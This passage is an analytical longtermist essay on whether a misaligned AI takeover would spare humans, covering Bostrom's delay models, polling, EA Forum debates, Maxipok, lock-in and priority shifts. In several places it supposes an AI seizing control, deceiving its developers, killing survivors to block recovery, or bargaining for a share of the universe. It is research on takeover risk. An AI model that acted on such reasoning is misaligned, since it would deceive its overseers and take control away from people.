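Preventing a takeover might require building superintelligence more slowly, which would also harm people if superintelligence could cure their diseases. Barnett thinks effective altruists who favour delay give this too little weight. He expects an AI civilization to have value of its own, so he thinks the clearest benefit of delay is protecting people alive now. But those people would wait longer for better medicine, and many would die waiting. Barnett agrees that delay is rational for someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but he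 thinks faster AI is the better personal choice for someone who puts that risk below about 15%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for people alive today, deliberately leaving aside future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

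(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In a second model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch immediately when it starts at 5%, but wait about eight months when it starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%.

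The risk in these models is the expected share of people who die, not the chance that the AI is misaligned. A misaligned superintelligence might spare people, so Bostrom says the highest tolerable chance of building one is "plausibly as high as 100%". But measuring risk by deaths assumes that all survivors get the 1,400 years, even those living under a misaligned AI. That assumption greatly affects the results. Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 50% chance of taking over, and that this chance falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then gives the delays in the middle column. The last column uses the same numbers but assumes that survivors of a takeover get only the 40 years they could have expected anyway.

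| Share of people a takeover kills | Best delay if survivors live 1,400 years | Best delay if survivors live 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.4 years | 9.3 years |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 5% | none | 9.1 years |

If the misaligned AI shares its medicine, a high chance of survival removes the case for delay. If it merely leaves people alone, survival shortens the best delay by only a few months, because people still lose nearly all the extra life that an aligned AI would have given them. A slightly kind AI could easily provide medicine, but an AI that spared people only because someone gave it something in return might do no more than keep them alive.

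With a 10% chance of takeover, as in the earlier example, launching immediately is the best choice in all six cases under the same model. People who accept Bostrom's assumptions and think takeover is fairly unlikely can therefore favour speed without expecting humans to survive a takeover.

They might not accept his assumptions, however. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. A person with a high tolerance for risk would accept a 33% chance of death in return for that growth. A more cautious person would accept 2% or less, because extra money is worth little to them compared with more years of life. If the AI also halved death rates, even the cautious person would accept about 25%.

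Those limits apply to the risk of death, so people should tolerate a higher chance of takeover if some of them would survive it. Someone who would accept a 2% risk of death should accept a 4% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity, or a 40% chance of one that kills 5%. This again assumes that survivors would enjoy the benefits and wouldn't mind being ruled by an AI.

Greenblatt gives a different rule, based on how much each further year of delay would reduce the risk of disaster. He thinks strong longtermists should keep waiting until another year lowers the risk by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cares only about existing people, and gets much less from each year of life after the first 500, should stop waiting when another year lowers it by about one percentage point. If that person cares only about deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance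 of takeover by about 1.1 points when a takeover kills 90% of people, by 2 points when it kills half, and by 20 points when it kills 5%. Greenblatt expects ordinary people to be closer to the longtermists, because they don't seem to care much about life extension but do care about avoiding the ruin of their society.

A LessWrong commenter also objected to Bostrom's use of expected deaths. The commenter argued that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find horrifying. Bostrom replied that the model covers only life expectancy and ignores how fairly the gains and losses are shared. He added that killing a random group of people might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. The objection applies directly to a takeover with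 survivors. If a takeover killed half of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 700 years, but most people would still call the takeover an atrocity.

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and says the race to build superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65. Bostrom does not present the models as policy advice, and he says they leave out a good deal. He would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, though he thinks it may be part of a better ethical view. His tentative advice is to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then perhaps pause briefly for safety work before using it widely.

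### What to tell the public

If the number of deaths matters this much to people who care mostly about the living, then what researchers tell them about it matters too. In 2023, Shulman objected to the way Yudkowsky and Soares talked about AI. Most people, he wrote, care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. Yudkowsky was saying on podcasts that everyone would almost certainly die. Shulman thought this was false, and that saying it without good grounds would be "deceptive rhetoric" that frightened people into supporting a cause Soares himself valued mainly for the sake of the distant future. Similarly, Shulman argued, climate activists shouldn't say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

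Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said his article explained only why an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them, and left the case for expecting indifference to other work. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also didn't think he had to mention every exotic way a person might live on, such as aliens reviving a stored mind. He pointed out that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers. He doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, and guessed that they would change their minds if they thought about it more.

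In a later exchange with Christiano, Soares was somewhat persuaded that leaving out the possibility of stored minds could mislead people, and considered adding footnotes about it. He also said that he usually tries to convince new audiences only that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 20 years is above 5%.

Shulman's objection holds even if Soares is sincere. A listener who hears "everyone will die" probably won't picture an AI that stores people's minds and sells them, and may well want to know if there is a substantial chance that most people would live. But Soares would be misleading people only if he said something he didn't believe or hadn't checked. If he is confident that nearly everyone would die, he should say so and explain that other researchers disagree.

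Christiano thought that arguing for a 100% chance of death after a takeover, rather than 50%, didn't improve the case for caution very much and often made the people arguing it look unreasonable. In a strict cost-benefit analysis, the higher figure does double the value of prevention, since with a 10% chance of takeover it raises expected deaths from 410 million to 820 million. But a 50% chance of death already justifies far more spending than Shulman and Thornley propose for AI safety, so an advocate gains little by defending the higher figure.

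Surveys don't show whether people worry more about extinction or about losing control. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 US adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Futurism, 67% of Americans expected AI to have consequences beyond human control. More people may therefore expect some loss of control than expect extinction. But "consequences beyond our control" could mean anything from lost jobs to a takeover, and people may not worry most about the outcome they think most likely.

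A closer comparison is Travis M.'s *Study Report*, a survey of 403 people in the United States that Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. It asked how much 16 possible problems with AI concerned them. Respondents were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. They were less concerned about superintelligence and about handing more and more decisions to AI, though on average they were at least somewhat concerned about both. The list did not include extinction. When asked about AI's overall effects, 43% were more concerned for society than for their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. This somewhat supports Soares's doubt that people care only about their own futures, but respondents may just expect the harm to fall on others.

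The 2026 poll also suggests that the prospect of death may not be enough by itself to move the public. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but still ranked other issues higher.

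## How the question has affected priorities among longtermists

Several researchers who have debated whether an AI would spare people say the answer hardly affects how much they care about AI risk. Other longtermists have shifted some of their attention from extinction to other dangers in recent years, but few give likely human survival as the reason.

### Three researchers who would not change course

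In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gave two reasons for concern about AI takeover. He considers even a 10% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, and he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilization, not just about whether people literally die. Evidence that people would probably survive could undermine only the first reason. If the chance of billions of deaths turned out to be 0.1%, other dangers might look just as urgent, but a takeover would still stop humanity from building the civilization he hopes for.

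Greenblatt's reason is that humans would lose power whether or not they survived, and the cosmic endowment would probably go to much worse uses. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says this reasoning holds, at least on typical worldviews, even if the estimated chance of extinction fell from 90% to 10%, or the expected share of people killed fell from 90% to 25%. The claim about deaths doesn't hold for someone who cares only about how many people die, and who might then rank takeover below nuclear war.

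Soares says he has given little thought to exactly what would happen to people. He mostly wants to make the future of the universe wonderful, and he thinks the fate of a few survivors matters little compared with who gets the resources of the reachable universe. One reader objected that Soares had changed the subject, since he had set out to explain why an AI would kill everyone and now seemed to be arguing that a takeover would be bad even if it didn't. Both claims can be true, but Soares's priorities are explained only by the claim that a takeover would be bad even if people survived.

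The three give very different odds of survival, so their agreement is some evidence that a longtermist's priorities don't depend on those odds. But all three had already chosen to work on AI risk. Someone who thought that likely human survival made the problem unimportant would probably have chosen other work.

### How the EA Forum classed a takeover

In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked EA Forum users to vote on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. A footnote defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds, so, as with Greaves's definition, an AI takeover that killed every human would not necessarily count as extinction.

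The definition of extinction made a large difference to people's estimates. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, held the same week of March 2025, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90% without one. He thinks an AI takeover is very likely and doubts that the AIs would count as life or matter morally, so he counts a world with only AIs as extinct.

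The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against putting extinction first, even though he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. He expects that most such catastrophes would not kill all humans, and that intelligent life from Earth would usually continue even if they did. He therefore classed preventing AI takeover as work to improve the future. William Kiely thought the footnote completely changed the ordinary meaning of the question, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction. Two people whose top priority was preventing AI takeover could therefore easily have voted on opposite sides.

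Tremlett proposed a new footnote. A world of morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, and a world of unconscious AIs without humans would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to agree about ethics before they could agree about what extinction was, and asked what to say about an AI with a small amount of moral value in one of its parts. He preferred a classification by MacAskill, which divides the work into four kinds:

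- ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future at all
- making human-controlled futures more likely
- making human-controlled futures better
- making AI-controlled futures better

Preventing a takeover is work of the second kind. Persuading or training an AI to spare people if it takes over is work of the fourth kind, because the AI would still be in control.

Many people who voted to put extinction first doubted that anyone could improve the future in other ways. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Manheim (2025) argues similarly in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, citing the complexity of long-term change and the lack of evidence about what works. But Maxime Riché pointed out in Tremlett's thread that technical alignment and AI governance are among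 the main ways to improve futures in which intelligent life survives. If so, part of the work of improving these futures is AI safety work and is therefore about as tractable.

MacAskill added that work on AI takeover had itself looked close to hopeless a decade earlier. He had been very sceptical of it but changed his mind after researchers worked out what to do and founded organizations that could employ people to do it. This is only one encouraging example, and he would need to compare it with problems that stayed hopeless to know how encouraging it is.

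One forum user described a case in which a misaligned AI takes over and keeps most humans alive, but the outcome is still somewhat worse, on a purely longtermist view, than the death of all life on Earth would have been. This is because aliens had an even chance of reaching most of the same space and would have used it better than the AI does.

### Maxipok and the case against it

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The panda future, in which a misaligned AI spares people, is not an OK outcome, so Maxipok has the same implications whether or not the AI would do so.

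In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argued in *Beyond Existential Risk* that longtermists should not follow this rule. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they could have used. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens. The gain from the action is

EV_x = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

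Someone who follows Maxipok counts only the gain from making catastrophe less likely and ignores the gain from improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs.

In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5%. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, then

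EV_x = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government, even though it does five times as much harm as good.

The rule would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and nobody could do much to change a future's value within either group. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any fairly good civilization would keep improving until it was nearly as good as possible. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. They also expect different groups to divide up space. Some groups might use their share well and others badly, so the future's value could fall almost anywhere between the two extremes.

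If a takeover would destroy only part of the future's value, more interventions could do as much good as preventing one. Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 10% and that a takeover loses 80% of the future's value. Lowering the chance to 9% would gain 0.8% of that value. A reform that made every human-controlled future 1% better would gain 0.9 × 1%, or 0.9%, without making a takeover any less likely.

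Takeover would still be a major concern. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On the same figures, AI takeover qualifies if people can change its probability by at least an eighth of a percentage point.

One reader of a summary on the EA Forum objected that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that showing that following it is sometimes a mistake doesn't provide a better rule. The reader also defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting changes for the worse leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. A takeover and a permanent human dictatorship would then both usually be existential catastrophes, so someone could follow Maxipok and work on either.

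Another reader thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. This practical advantage of Maxipok also applies to AI takeover, which no government wants. A third reader argued that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out and nobody could do much to change the total. That would be a reason to concentrate on reaching such a division safely, and a single AI that took everything would prevent that division.

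### The shift that Hutchinson noticed

A few months later, Hutchinson asked why longtermists had become so much less focused on extinction. She wrote that a decade earlier they had mostly worried about events that would kill everyone, but that they now often worried about a small group using AI to gain extreme power, which they didn't expect to cause human extinction.

She found three changes in the world that might justify this. AI systems turned out to understand human goals fairly well, so a takeover by an AI with utterly alien goals looks less likely. AI has progressed quickly but continuously, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control a superintelligence but may not give governments time to adapt. The US federal government has also been unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

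All three concern how likely a takeover or a human power grab is, not whether a misaligned AI would spare people. But survival does bear on one of the reasons she had ranked AI takeover above human misuse of AI. She reasoned that human rulers usually have some use for other humans, while an AI with very different goals may have none. If the AI would probably keep people alive anyway, this difference between the two dangers shrinks.

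Hutchinson also suspected that longtermists had changed their focus for reasons that were not good evidence. The turnover of OpenAI's board made AI companies' pursuit of power vivid, and American politics became more divided. More people outside the longtermist community now work on AI, and they find concentrated power more believable than extinction, so longtermists have an incentive to emphasize it. One commenter thought this last point could explain the whole shift. Another, Jordan Arel, suggested that the people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists. In that case, longtermists' priorities would appear to have changed even if no individual's had.

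Another possible explanation is concern about vast suffering, since someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may fear a terrible future more than one with no people in it. Hutchinson doubted this explanation because the strongest arguments she knew that such a terrible future might happen involved misaligned AI rather than human rulers.

MacAskill replied that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one, and supported this with two estimates. He thought there was a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization at more than 50%, though somewhat lower if people also have to be able to predict its effect. Neither estimate depends on his view that humans would survive most AI takeovers.

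He attributed part of the shift to a more ordinary cause, which is that human power concentration is more neglected. By his estimate, effective altruists and AI safety researchers put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If each doubling of resources achieves about the same amount, an extra person would do equal good on either problem if human power concentration were a tenth to a hundredth as important. For a longtermist who thinks value is linear, this difference in neglect matters far more than the chance that humans survive a takeover.

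### A survey of 16 people

MacAskill also reported a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked participants to rank nine areas by priority for assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. The combined ranking was as follows.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
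| 3 (tie) | AI's effects on reasoning, coordination and decisions |
| 3 (tie) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to fill in the form were probably not typical. He offered the result as some evidence that priorities had shifted, but with no earlier survey for comparison, it shows only the participants' priorities in February. The question was also about where to send one more person, so a participant could think misaligned AI was the larger problem and still rank it second because so many people already work on it. The ranking does not show what the participants thought about human survival either. They were evidently not ranking dangers by the chance of extinction alone, because biological risks,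 which include some of the most direct ways to kill everyone, came fifth.

### Whether the effects of a takeover would last

If an AI takeover would change the direction of civilization without ending it, a longtermist needs evidence that the change would last. Hutchinson had focused on extinction largely because she doubted that most other changes last.

MacAskill and Assadi considered what someone should do if they think that only the end of civilization has permanent effects. Such a person should maximize the chance that the civilization humans began survives in some form. They wouldn't work on AI alignment at all, because an AI that killed every human would carry that civilization on. This would surprise anyone who used doubt about lasting influence as a reason to fear AI takeover.

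They don't share the doubt, and think it reasonably likely that some values or institutions will become effectively permanent this century ("lock-in"). An AI can copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with an earlier version to check that its goals haven't changed. Space may also favour defenders, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and a defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever first settled a star system might then keep it.

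Hutchinson found some of this plausible. Dictatorships often end when the dictator dies, and an AI need not die. But new technology has often overturned the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a lot of new technology quickly. When a commenter suggested that the first missions to other galaxies would determine the future's values, she replied that faster ships might overtake them. A reader of the paper on Maxipok worried instead that an AI that kept learning might come to understand its own goals differently, and so change its behaviour without ever choosing new goals.

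The case for preventing extinction needs some of the same evidence. Ben Millwood pointed out that preventing extinction has enormous long-run effects only if the danger later becomes very low, since otherwise people have only postponed it. Most people who expect the danger to fall think settling space will protect humanity, but settlement might protect ideas and institutions in the same way, including bad ones. Vasco Grilo asked whether extra work towards a change matters for long, even if the change is permanent. For example, a permanent European ban on battery cages might have come anyway, in which case more campaigning would have brought it forward by perhaps three to ten years. By the same reasoning, stopping one AI takeover has lasting value only if another doesn't follow soon after.

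The philosophers in the 2025 symposium disagreed about which permanent outcome was more likely. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Andreas Mogensen of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had a gut feeling that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

A takeover by a superintelligence seems more likely to last than most political changes, because it would leave no one able to reverse it. If its effects did fade, though, human survival would matter more to longtermists, because survivors might regain control. If survivors had a 1% chance of recovering the whole future, lowering the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90% to 10% would save 0.8% of the future's value. That is about ten million times as much as it would save if survivors could get at most a billionth of the cosmic endowment. An AI that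 foresaw a possible recovery would have a reason to prevent it, perhaps by killing the survivors.

### Which work gains and which loses

If humans would probably survive a takeover by misaligned AI, preventing one loses the most priority for people who valued it only as a way to prevent extinction. Hutchinson, who had relied heavily on extinction in setting her priorities, is now inclined to rank risks that would leave humans alive somewhat higher than she used to, though she worries that she is partly following the general mood. Greenblatt's and Soares's priorities would barely change.

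People who think some AI takeovers would be worse than others have more reason to try to improve the aims of an AI that might take over. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, MacAskill said that a misaligned AI could have a wide range of goals, some much better than others, and that the character that developers give their systems today might influence which goals it ends up with. Suppose again that the chance of a takeover is 10% and that the AI's future would be worth 0.2. Raising that value to 0.25 would do as much good as lowering the chance of takeover to about 9.4%. MacAskill said in the symposium that almost nobody is interested in making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better, so the first people to try might find easy ways to help.

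MacAskill still thinks that most of the value of work on AI character lies in futures where the AI is aligned. Giving an AI a vision of the good also has risks. An AI with no goals of its own has no reason to seek power, and if it starts deceiving people, its developers know that something has gone wrong. Deception is harder to interpret when the AI has good intentions. MacAskill's main reply is that an AI learns from the writing of people who have goals, so if developers give it no goals, it may pick up worse ones. He considers this a question for experiments.

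Work on deals with AIs gains priority for a related reason. MacAskill would like developers to make AIs averse to risk, so that they prefer a certain modest reward to a small chance of controlling everything. Suppose an AI thinks a takeover attempt has a 20% chance of success and expects humans to shut it down if it fails. If it values resources linearly, it will reject any offer of less than a fifth of the universe. But if one solar system would give it half the satisfaction it could ever have, it will accept a guarantee of one solar system, provided it trusts humans to keep their side of the deal. A deal that prevents a takeover saves everything a takeover would lose, while a promise from the AI to spare people if it wins would save only what their survival is worth, and nobody could enforce it.

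Preventing pandemics should become a higher priority for people who still put extinction first, because a pandemic that killed everyone before AIs could manage on their own would leave no one to settle space. Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way that intelligent life from Earth could end. He doubts that another species would develop anything like human technological culture, while MacAskill thinks one probably would while Earth remains habitable. If such a species had a 50% chance of appearing and would do as well as humans, human extinction in a pandemic would lose half of the future's value, less than the 80% lost to a takeover in the earlier example. If Mogensen is right, extinction in a pandemic would lose nearly all of that value. Some organizations have acted on this concern. Tobias Häberli said that Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, had just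 announced one on biodefence that focuses more on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects do.

Work on limiting concentrations of human power has gained the most priority in the recent shift, though the likelihood that people would survive under AI is a small part of the case for it. People would be alive but without control of their future under either a human dictator or a merciful AI, so a longtermist has to compare what each would do with the rest of space. A commenter on Hutchinson's post observed that a dictator might also make an AI takeover easier by handing more and more control to AI to stay in power.

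Many projects reduce several of these risks at once, such as Hutchinson's examples of pausing AI development and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. jackva went further in *jackva's quick takes*, questioning whether the forum should have held its 2025 debate at all. jackva argued that few projects clearly help with only extinction or only the quality of the future, and that weighing the two against each other in public could alienate potential allies. The distinction matters more to someone choosing between careers in, say, biodefence and the character of AI systems, because the two have much less in common.
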